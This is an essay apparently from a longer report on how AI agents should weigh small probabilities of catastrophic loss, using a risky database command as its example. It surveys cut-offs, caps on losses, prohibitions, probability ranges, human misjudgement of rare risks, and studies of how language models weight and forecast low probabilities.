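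A hypothetical case shows the difference between the two complaints. Suppose an engineer connects the command to a well-tested random number generator that destroys the records in exactly 1 of 5,000 runs. That probability is reliable, and the expected utility of running the command is about −1. Someone who would still run it must think that even a correct small probability should get less weight than the formula gives it. If a model instead guesses a 30% risk for software it has never seen, the probability is not small, so the only possible complaint is that the guess is unreliable.

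For the database, the unreliability of a probability is a more serious problem than its smallness. The break-even risk of 1 in 10,000 is a trillion times higher than Pascal's probability, and people routinely take precautions against smaller risks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt or helmet is sensible, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. Even on that view, a risk of 1 in 10,000 is hard to dismiss as too small to matter.

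Four rules compete with the plain calculation. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10,000, they decide as follows:

| Rule | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected utility | acts | acts | refuses | refuses |
| Ignore risks below 1 in 1,000 | acts | acts | acts | refuses |
| Count no loss above 1,000 | acts | acts | acts | refuses |
| Forbid, or ask a person | refuses or asks | refuses or asks | refuses or asks | refuses or asks |
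| Use a range ten times either way | acts | undecided | undecided | refuses |

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that in some situations people who maximize expected utility will very likely end up needlessly poor and near death. He proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities attached to them. Pascal would then keep his wallet, because one in 10 quadrillion would count as zero and the mugger's offer would be worth nothing.

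In the database example, the same rule with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 makes the agent run the command at a stated risk of 1 in 2,000, even though the expected utility is −4. A cut-off of one in a million would change nothing, because the command is worth running at risks that low anyway. In a choice like this one, a cut-off matters only if it is above the break-even point, and then it always makes the agent accept more risk. The decision also still depends on the model's number. With the 1 in 1,000 cut-off, if the model answers 0.05% on Monday and 0.2% on Tuesday, the agent runs the command on Monday but not on Tuesday.

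Supporters give different reasons for ignoring probabilities below a cut-off. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* bases the cut-off on the limits of what people can know, so it addresses the unreliability of the probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post written with expected-utility AI systems in mind, bases it on the meaning of expected value. A 10% chance of a dollar is worth ten cents because ten such deals bring in a dollar on average. If an agent will never meet enough similar deals for the rare event to be likely, the average is a poor guide to what will happen. On this reasoning, the cut-off has to depend on the number of runs. An agent that runs a command once might ignore a 1 in 20,000 risk of disaster, but over 10,000 runs the chance of at least one disaster is 39%.

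#### Risks that add up

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Many cut-offs for ignoring small probabilities would exclude that risk, yet someone who crossed a road this way every day for 70 years would have nearly a one in five chance of serious injury.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a threshold for *de minimis* risks, those small enough to ignore, either leads people to ignore risks they shouldn't, including the certain death of a person, or is unusable for ordinary agents with limited information. If 10,000 separate actions each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone, at least one death is over 99% likely, yet a threshold of 1 in 1,000 excludes every one of the risks. Adding up the risks before applying the threshold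 avoids this, but then the agent has to estimate the total, including the risk from actions it hasn't considered yet.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, discuss a reply by Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. It probably does help reviewers ration their attention, since they can't examine every conceivable failure. But that is a much weaker reason to discard a risk the agent has already found and estimated than to stop searching for more.

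#### How finely to divide the outcomes

The effect of a cut-off also depends on how someone describes the danger. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives the example of a catastrophic pandemic between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. The chance is tiny for that hour and for every other hour, so a naive cut-off could exclude the whole risk from the calculation. In the database example, a 1% risk might consist of twenty causes at 1 in 2,000 each. An agent that checks each cause against a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 ignores all twenty and runs a command with an expected utility of −99.

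Beckstead and Thomas add that using a cut-off can mean ignoring an improvement that has no drawbacks. If two commands are identical except that one also keeps a copy of the records, and the copy would help only in failures less likely than the cut-off, the commands count as equally good under the rule.

They formulate, but don't endorse, a repair called *tail discounting*. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the lower tail if the probability of getting that outcome or a worse one is at most some small ε, and in the upper tail if the probability of getting that outcome or a better one is at most ε. The agent compares its options without the tails and uses the tails only to break ties. The twenty causes now count together, because they all lead to lost records and the probability of that outcome is 1%. The agent also chooses the free copy, because the tails break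 the tie in the copy's favor.

Tail discounting still treats nearly equal probabilities very differently. Beckstead and Thomas describe a chance just below the threshold that 10^80 people suffer for a year. The rule rates this as no worse than a chance greater by one part in a trillion that one person suffers for an hour. An ordinary cut-off creates a similar jump. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the database command has a calculated value of +1 at a stated risk of 0.099% and −9 at 0.1%, and no model's estimate is accurate enough to justify that difference.

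Attempts to repair the cut-off have had mixed success. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version, including tail discounting, either still lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide the matter or produces circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid the problem. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how *abnormal* an event would be instead of how probable it is. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is very improbable but not abnormal, whereas three tested safeguards failing at once would call for an explanation. This test might suit software engineers, who often know what normal operation looks like but not how often it fails. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reply with three arguments,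 aimed mainly at the theory's continued reliance on ignoring some risks.

### Capping the loss

An agent can instead keep every probability and cap the size of the loss. The cap then replaces the real loss in the break-even formula. With a cap of 1,000 units and a gain of 1, the break-even risk is about 1 in 1,000, so the cap and the cut-off agree in the table. If a command gains 100 units instead, the capped break-even risk rises to about 9%, while the cut-off stays at 1 in 1,000. A cap on gains also protects Pascal from the mugger. If no reward can be worth more than 10^15 happy days, the expected value of the mugger's best offer is a tenth of a day.

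The cap is the tidier rule because it avoids sudden jumps and doesn't depend on how anyone divides the causes. But it makes the agent indifferent between a bad outcome and a far worse one once both reach the cap. Suppose the cap is 10,000 and two commands each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster. The first gains 1 unit and could lose 10,000. The second gains 2 units and could lose 10 million. With the cap, both have an expected loss of 0.5 units, so the agent picks the second, although its expected utility without the cap is about −498.

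Beckstead and Thomas give a starker case, decided by a coin toss. If it lands heads, 10 billion people suffer for a year under the first option and 10^80 people do under the second. If it lands tails, one person has one enjoyable day under the first option and two under the second. A theory with a low enough limit on how bad an outcome can be ranks the second option higher, because the extra suffering adds almost nothing and the extra enjoyable day still counts. Both probabilities here are 50%, so a limit meant for tiny probabilities also changes choices that involve ordinary ones.

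Past losses can also affect a capped calculation. Suppose the cap of 10,000 covers a company's total losses for the year, and a fire has already cost 9,000. Losing the records now adds at most 1,000, so the break-even risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The agent accepts a larger risk because of a fire unrelated to the command. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same objection on a larger scale, arguing that with an upper limit on value, lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty could count as trivial because things had gone well in other galaxies.

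A cap is reasonable when the loss has a maximum. A company worth 100,000 units can't lose more than that, so capping its loss at that figure is accurate. But its customers can lose more, and a cap based on the company's worth would leave out their losses.

### Forbidding the action or asking a person

Under a prohibition, the decision does not depend on the stated probability. An agent that may never run a command that could destroy the records will refuse whether the stated probability is 0%, 1% or anything in between. Each needless refusal still loses up to 1 unit of utility. The prohibition can also be justified on grounds other than expected utility. The records belong to customers who never agreed to the gamble, and many people would object to it even if the average result were good.

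Read strictly, a prohibition on anything that "could" damage the records forbids nearly every command, since nearly every command has some non-zero chance of doing so. It also forbids doing nothing, because a neglected disk may fill up and crash the database. The best-known rule of this type is the precautionary principle, which requires measures against an activity that can lead to a catastrophe even when science hasn't fully established the cause and effect. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) examines an argument by Peterson (2006) that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational decision making.

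Defenders of the principle can require a minimum level of evidence before it applies, or add a cut-off for trivial risks. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) likewise discusses ignoring improbable outcomes together with moral absolutism, the view that some acts are always wrong. A cut-off makes an absolute rule possible to follow, but the decision then depends on the probability again, and all the objections to cut-offs apply.

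A prohibition works better when the program can check whether it applies. An agent can follow the rule "Never delete a table that has no verified backup" without estimating a probability. The rule's author still had to judge that such deletions are dangerous enough to forbid, but could take time over it and look at past accidents. The rule will miss dangers its author didn't think of.

If having a person review a command takes staff time worth 0.1 units, the review uses up a tenth of the command's gain. That is worthwhile if reviews prevent at least one loss of 10,000 units in every 100,000 commands. They may not, because the reviewer may have no better idea of the risk than the model and may approve requests by habit after hundreds of harmless ones. The better argument for a reviewer is that, besides accepting or refusing the command, she can look for a backup, ask what the command is for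 or run it on a copy first.

### Reporting a range

The fourth rule directly addresses unreliability. The agent calculates expected utility at the lowest and highest plausible risk and checks whether the range crosses break-even. A range from one in a million to 1 in 20,000 gives expected utilities between about +1 and +0.5, so the agent acts. A range from 0.1% to 1% gives −9 to −99, so it refuses. A range from 0% to 1% gives +1 to −99, which crosses break-even, so the calculation doesn't determine whether the agent should act.

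That third result may be the usual one for rare catastrophes. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes two families of proposals for choosing with imprecise probabilities. When small differences in probability matter, one family leaves the agent indifferent between the options and the other leaves their ranking indeterminate. Neither is much use to a program that must either run the command or not.

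The program could judge each action by its worst plausible result and refuse whenever the top of the probability range is above 1 in 10,000. If the model habitually gives 1% as its upper limit, the agent will then be as overcautious as a floor effect would make it. If the program builds the range by multiplying and dividing the model's estimate by ten, and the model has rounded a small risk down to 0%, both ends of the range will also be 0%. The program will then treat the risk as certainly absent.

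A supporter of expected utility would average over the range instead. Suppose the true risk is either zero or 1%. The average is below break-even only if the 1% figure has less than a 1 in 100 chance of being right. On this view, doubt about a stated 1% is a weak reason to run the command, because mild doubt leaves the average far above break-even. The weights are also guesses, and a supporter of ranges would say that the rule is meant to avoid inventing them. Still, when the range is wide and the loss is large, almost any weights favor refusal.

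### The case for unrestricted expected value

Beckstead and Thomas show that every rule for valuing uncertain prospects has an unpleasant feature. In their main example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability below 1 in 10^21.

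There are three ways to respond. A *reckless* theory accepts every swap, so however tiny the probability, it prefers some vast payoff at that probability to a modest payoff for sure. A *timid* theory rejects at least one swap, because at that point no increase in the payoff makes up for a slight drop in probability. The third option is to accept every swap but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means giving up transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C).

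The same series works for losses. An agent with a cap of 10,000 prefers a 99.9% chance of losing 100,000 units to a certain loss of 10,000, because it counts the larger loss as only 10,000 and so gives the gamble an expected loss of 9,990. This is a clear mistake, and the probability involved is not tiny. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are, if anything, stronger against timidity about losses than about gains.

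Wilkinson defends the reckless answer, which he calls Fanaticism, without assuming that expected value theory is true. One of his arguments uses *scale independence*, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. A cap violates this principle. With a cap of 10,000, an agent prefers a certain loss of 600 to an even chance of losing 1,500. If both losses are ten times larger, it prefers the gamble, because it counts the loss of 15,000 as only 10,000. If a rule keeps scale independence but rejects Fanaticism, there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, for which the rule ranks no value at the lower probability above even a trivial value at the higher one.

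These arguments are strongest for moral value. Wilkinson accepts that a person's first dollar can matter more than the hundredth, so a company that cares only about its own money can reject scale independence. Monton also argues that maximizing expected value works well over very many decisions, but that a person lives only once and makes too few for extreme long shots to succeed. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life but less convincing for moral choices, where the decisions of countless people add up. By the same reasoning, Monton's argument fits a firm with one irreplaceable database better than a developer whose agents work for thousands of firms.

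Recklessness also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of the St. Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected utility is infinite, so it counts as better than every prize it could pay. They also prove, from weak assumptions, that a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff for sure. They think the practical consequences are unclear, but Barrett argues that such an agent would have to spend its time pursuing tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. Wilkinson himself argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the expected value of humanity's future is plausibly undefined, in which case expected value theory alone would never rank one real option above another.

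The defense of Fanaticism gives good reason not to build a cut-off or cap into one's values, but little support for using a model's stated probability, because the devil's tickets and Wilkinson's gambles come with exact probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that recklessness may look foolish partly because people can't help worrying, at such stakes, about bad evidence or being tricked, and those worries are justified in the alley and database cases.

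### How exact the number has to be

The practical defense of the calculation is that the agent needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the break-even probability. Wilkinson observes that Fanaticism can require great precision but never unlimited precision, because for an outcome of a given value there is generally some probability low enough to ignore. The cut-off therefore follows from the expected-utility calculation itself and varies with the stakes. With a gain of 1, it is about 1 in 10,000 for a loss of 10,000 and about 1 in a billion for a loss of a billion.

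This defense fails when the range of plausible risks includes the break-even probability, and it fails badly when an adversary sets the stakes. The mugger waits for Pascal to state a probability, then promises enough to lower the break-even probability to a hundredth of it. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him plan against future muggings. An operator can similarly fix the size of each loss in advance, so that text the agent reads during a task can't raise it.

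An operator can also change the action so that the decision no longer depends on the disputed number. Suppose that making a backup first reduces the gain by 0.2 units, to 0.8, and that the command can't damage the backup. Even if the command destroys the original records 1% of the time, it is worth running as long as the backup fails in fewer than about 1 in 125 cases. The operator can measure that failure rate, and 375 successful test restores in a row would put its 95% upper bound at about 1 in 125.

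## What human judgement of rare events implies for models

Even when a model derives a small probability carefully, it has to judge some quantities directly, such as how often two safeguards fail for the same reason. Models learned to make such judgments from text written mostly by people, and people estimate rare events badly. Whether models share this weakness depends partly on its cause. If it comes from the limits of human memory, a model that can look up accident statistics may avoid it. If it comes from too little evidence or from the way someone asks the question, a model will probably have the same problem.

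### Judged causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of an American civic group about 41 causes of death in the United States. In some experiments, participants picked the more common of two causes and estimated how many times more common it was. In others, they estimated the yearly deaths from each cause after learning one true figure, either about 50,000 for motor vehicle accidents or about 1,000 for electrocution.

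The true figures covered about six orders of magnitude, but the average estimates covered only about three. Participants overestimated rare causes such as botulism and underestimated common ones such as stroke and diabetes. They also gave too much weight to dramatic causes. They judged tornadoes to be deadlier than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Participants who had learned the lower reference figure generally gave lower estimates for the other causes.

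Later researchers questioned how much of this was bias. Benjamin and Dougan (1997), in *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, argued that people know most about the risks facing their own age group (few 20-year-olds, for example, lose friends to a stroke), and that the estimates look much less biased when compared with those risks. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) tested four explanations and found that two fitted people's judgments best, about equally well. In one, people recall deaths among those they know, and in the other, they have a rough sense of each frequency that is pulled toward the average.

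The second explanation has the clearest implication for models, because it doesn't depend on a human flaw. Suppose a typical cause kills 1,000 people a year, and the evidence about one cause suggests 10. If the uncertainty in that evidence is as large as the variation in death tolls between causes, the best estimate is about 100, midway between the two figures on a log scale. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse uses the same reasoning. A language model with equally vague evidence should also give about 100, even if its training text contained no human errors. Its estimates for rare risks would then be too high on average, even though each was reasonable given the evidence.

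### How noise raises estimates near zero

Random errors can push estimates of rare events upward even if a person reasons correctly, as Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, showed. In their model, a person estimates a probability by counting the remembered cases in which the event happened and dividing by the number of all remembered cases. Each time the person checks a case, there is a small probability d of misreading it, so that a case with the event counts as one without it, or the reverse. If the true share is p, correct readings contribute (1 − d) × p to the average estimate, and misreadings of the other cases contribute d × (1 − p). Together they give

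average estimate = (1 − 2d) × p + d.

With a 1% chance of misreading each case, the formula gives these averages:

| True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 1.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.098% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.001% |

When the true probability is 50%, overlooking real disasters and mistaking harmless cases for disasters cancel out on average. When it is near zero, the second error dominates because almost every case is harmless. The average estimate therefore stops falling at about 1%, and two risks well below that get almost the same estimate even if one is a hundred times more likely than the other.

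The same process can also produce an estimate of exactly zero. If a person remembers 100 harmless cases and has a 1% chance of misreading each one, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that they misread none and estimate the risk at 0%. Otherwise, their estimate is 1% or higher. Solving the formula for the true risk doesn't help much, because the result depends heavily on the exact value of d. An average estimate of 1.1% implies a true risk of about 0.1% if d is 1%, but zero if d is 1.1%.

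These errors can pass ordinary consistency checks. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Noise adds d to each of the four estimates, but two of them are added and two subtracted, so the errors cancel on average. Costello and Watts found in two experiments that people's answers, combined in this way, came very close to zero. For the same reason, estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100% on average. So if a model answers "1%" for an event and "99%" for its opposite, a program can't use that consistency to determine whether the true risk is 1% or 1 in 100,000.

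Splitting the event into parts is a more revealing check. If someone estimates the probabilities of n mutually exclusive parts separately, their sum exceeds the estimate for the whole event by (n − 1) × d on average. People reliably show this gap, and it grows with the number of parts.

The account applies to language models only by analogy, because a model has no list of remembered cases to check. Costello and Watts say that noise from other sources could have the same effect, and earlier accounts placed the noise elsewhere. In one of them, people also count memories that only resemble the event. For the database command, they would count reports of near misses as reports of lost records, and a model trained on incident reports could plausibly make the same mistake.

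### The same question in percentages and as "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament asked 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 80 experts about catastrophic risks to humanity, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023). The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample saw ten example probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

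| Group and way of answering | Median for human extinction by 2100 | Median for extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. In an expected-utility calculation where a catastrophe would lose 10,000 units, that change would shrink the expected loss from 500 units to less than a thousandth of a unit. If the public had answered only the percentage question, its 5% would have looked like independent support for the experts' 6%.

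The ratio between the two median estimates hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Medians don't show how any one person answered, but this suggests that people had some idea of how the risks compared but almost no idea how large they were. The same could be true of a language model, in which case its rankings of risks would be more useful than the probabilities it states.

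The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change caused the drop. The examples may have caused most of it. Both median answers are slightly less likely than the 1 in 10 million given for a newborn becoming president, as if respondents had looked for an event of about the right rarity and gone a little further. This is a reason for caution about ranking a risk against known events, because the choice of reference events may determine the answer.

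The format could matter too, since people usually see percentages used for elections or rain, and odds used for lotteries. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone expressing the same faint worry as "1 in X" instead of a percentage may therefore choose a larger X, which means a smaller probability. The review recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. However, it advises against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because readers may take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500.

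Separating the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples would take four groups of respondents. Two would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X", and one group in each pair would see the examples. If the lightning example appeared as "0.0003%" and the answers still fell to one in millions, the examples would be the main cause.

Noise in memory doesn't explain the second set of answers. A person who counts disasters among 10,000 remembered cases can report zero or 1 in 10,000, but nothing in between. Counting would require at least 15 million memories to produce an answer of 1 in 15 million, so these respondents must have reached their answers another way. The noise account may still describe judgments about events that people have experienced many times.

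### How far skilled forecasters disagree

The superforecasters had far more practice with probabilities than the public, but they also disagreed widely. Among those who gave a nonzero probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Others answered exactly zero, and the data don't show whether they considered extinction impossible or just thought the risk was too small to bother writing down.

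Some of this spread reflects real disagreement about AI, and a few extreme answers widen it. Other results suggest that small probabilities are hard to estimate in themselves. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers generally spanned more orders of magnitude for extinction by 2030 than for extinction by 2100, even though there is less room to disagree about the nearer date. The AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. A median does not show this spread, and a mean would depend mostly on the few highest answers, as it does for a model's repeated estimates.

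Morris reports that, even after discussion, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end of the tournament as at the start on the questions where they had disagreed most. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a later project in which 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the risk of an AI catastrophe. One group put the risk at about 25% and the other at about 0.1%, and they converged very little. Extra effort evidently doesn't guarantee a more reliable estimate, and the same may be true of a model that reasons for longer about a catastrophe.

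### Later work on eliciting low probabilities

The institute recognized the problem, and in 2023 Morris set out a plan to test whether well-paid top forecasters can compare very small probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. The institute was also testing new ways of asking for such probabilities. One idea was to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

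According to the plan, some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as 0.001%. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the plan, replied that people are much more likely to write 0.001% when they believe 0.000001% than the other way round. If he is right, raising every low forecast would add to an existing overestimate. He also suggested asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down. A program could easily question a model this way.

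A year later, Karger still told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since compared the participants' forecasts with events. On 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. This is evidence about near-term forecasting, but it doesn't test how people handle probabilities far below one percent. The institute doesn't appear to have published results from simulated worlds or comparison questions.

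### Feedback and experience

People estimate probabilities much better when they soon learn what happened. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched the observed frequencies. Forecasters make these predictions every day and see the result within hours. Rain is also common, so they can learn from their mistakes, which nobody can do when predicting human extinction.

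*Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people who learn about options by trying them repeatedly tend to choose as though rare events were less likely than they are, while people who read a description of the odds tend to give rare events too much weight. Small samples explain part of this difference, because someone who tries an option 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 5% of the time. When people have both experience and a written probability, experience often influences them more. No one can have experienced extinction, because anyone able to think about the risk has survived so far.

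Maier and colleagues then tested a case in which people knew the probabilities beforehand and saw the results. In each of 100 rounds, 157 participants chose between a safe lottery, with a 50% chance of one penny, and a risky one, with a 47.5% chance of ten pence and a 5% chance of "extinction", which ended all further earnings. In one version, participants who went extinct kept what they had already won, and in the other they lost it.

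When players keep their winnings, the best strategy is to play safe for 56 rounds and take the risk in the last 44. Only about 10% of players would survive all 44, but players have fewer future winnings to lose as the game nears its end. Participants took more risks toward the end but were still far from the best strategy. When extinction also wiped out past winnings, their choices were very close to optimal. At round 50, the estimated share of risky choices was 47% in the first version and 10% in the second. People can evidently take an irreversible loss into account when they know its probability. But a 5% risk is not rare, and the experiment did not test how people would estimate an unknown risk.

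Attention may also explain why people both ignore and exaggerate rare risks. Morris writes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but overweight it once someone asks them to think about it. If models behave similarly, their error would depend on how a system uses them. An agent working on a task might never consider that a command could destroy the records, but might give a probability that is much too high if its scaffold prompts it about that specific danger.

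### Probability weighting in models

Researchers have tested language models for a related human tendency. In prospect theory, an influential description of how people choose between gambles, people replace each stated probability p with a decision weight w(p). One common formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Small probabilities get too much weight when γ is below 1 and too little when it is above 1.

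*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offered seven models lotteries from an earlier experiment with people and estimated γ from the models' choices. Five fitted prospect theory well enough to meet the study's standard for reliability. The last two columns below apply the formula to stated probabilities of 10% and 1%.

| Chooser | γ | Weight given to 10% | Weight given to 1% |
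|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier experiment) | 0.685 | 17% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.577 | 19% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 14% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.867 | 13% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.888 | 0.14% | 1 in 590,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.645 | 0.025% | 1 in 19 million |

Three models overweight small probabilities to different degrees and two almost ignore them. This suggests that the models didn't simply inherit human weighting, which would have put their values of γ near the human one. The last column is an extrapolation, since the original lotteries had no probabilities below 10%. The prompts also instructed GPT-5 Mini and Gemini not to calculate expected values, so their results don't show how they would choose without that instruction.

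Training for mathematical reasoning seems to reduce the distortion. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much like an agent that maximizes expected payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5 and were strongly influenced by the order of the options and by whether the prompt described gains or losses. Neither group closely resembled people, whose choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with expected payoff, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

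Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. People moved closer to maximizing expected payoff, while all seven frontier models moved away from it, the reasoning models moderately and the conversational ones sharply. Nearly all the other open models shifted sharply too, including those trained to reason. Like DeLLMa's 64 sampled states, lists this short would usually leave out a rare catastrophe.

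The estimated weights are less certain than the division into two groups. One version of prospect theory gave a γ of 0.79, a mild distortion, while another fitted to the same choices gave 0.13, an extreme one. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles and advises against treating the parameters as precise estimates.

A second experiment supports the finding about reasoning. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, choose between a sure payment and a gamble with stated odds. When the model reasoned before answering, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the payment, and its decision weights were close to the stated probabilities. Emotional prompts easily disrupted this behavior. One that told the model to feel fear made it refuse nearly every gamble, and one that induced anger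 made it accept some gambles with a lower expected value than the sure payment.

All of these experiments measure how a model uses a probability it already has, not whether it can estimate an unknown one. If a prompt states that a command has a 1% chance of destroying the records, a reasoning model may weigh that 1% correctly. The same model could still write "1%" for a command whose true risk is 1 in 100,000. A scaffold that multiplies in code would remove the distorted weighting but not the error in the estimate. Barkan and colleagues' results on programming contracts fit this distinction between estimating a probability and using it.

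One result from Tak and colleagues is closer to the case of an unknown risk. They had Qwen3-4B choose between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds, matched so that neither had a higher expected value. The model strongly preferred the known odds, even when it reasoned first. An agent with this preference might choose a command with a measured failure rate over a new one that is probably safer. That could be sensible caution, but it departs from the expected-utility rule the model followed when it had the numbers.

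### Testing models on the human tasks

No published study appears to give language models the causes-of-death task. Results from the unchanged task would be hard to interpret, because American death statistics are widely published and a model could answer by recalling them. The experiments with answer scales on models are more relevant, but they mostly concern confidence in quiz answers.

The two reference figures from 1978 would make a better test with events that have no published frequencies. Researchers could tell a model either that one kind of software fault occurs 50,000 times a year or that another occurs 1,000 times, and then ask how often a third kind occurs. Both statements could be true, so the answer could reasonably change somewhat. But if the estimate for a very rare fault rose and fell with the reference figure across many such pairs, the model would have little information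 of its own about that fault.

Splitting an event into parts would give a rough measure of the error in a model's estimates without any record of outcomes. Suppose a model puts the chance that a command destroys the records at 1%, and its separate estimates for twenty mutually exclusive causes add up to 20%. The formula from Costello and Watts then gives an error rate, d, of 1%. A habit of writing "1%" for anything unlikely would produce the same result, so the test can't identify the source of the error. Either way, the model's estimates would be useless for deciding whether to run a command with a break-even risk of 1 in 10,000.

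## Whether forecasts below one percent can be tested

When a model estimates a 0.1% risk that a clean-up command will do harm and the command then does none, the result is almost no evidence about whether the forecast was accurate. A harmless run would have been nearly as likely if the true risk were 1% or one in a million. Testers can learn more by collecting many such forecasts and counting how often the events happen, but they need far more of them as the probabilities shrink.

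### How many questions a test needs

The upper bound of 3/n, used earlier for harmless commands, also applies to forecasts. If a model answers "0.1%" to a set of questions, the tester needs about 3,000 such questions, with none of the events occurring, to support a rate below 0.1%, and about three million to support a rate below one in a million.

Confirming that a very small forecast is about right takes thousands of questions, but large errors can be found with fewer. If a model gives a 1% chance to events that are much less likely, about 300 questions without an event are enough to show that 1% is too high. If it gives a one-in-a-million chance on each of 1,000 questions and one event happens, the forecasts are very probably too low, because together they implied only a 0.1% chance of any event.

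The questions also have to be independent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. These events contained 72,136 yes-or-no questions, but many were linked. For example, a basketball championship produces one question for each team, and a single result settles them all. The number of independent questions is therefore much closer to 1,367, and only some of those had low forecasts. This makes the dataset less useful for testing forecasts well below 0.1% than 72,136 independent questions would be.

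The choice of questions can also bias the count. Many testers use backtesting, which means asking a model about past events as if they were still in the future. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can be resolved today only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset they examined had resolved early in this way.

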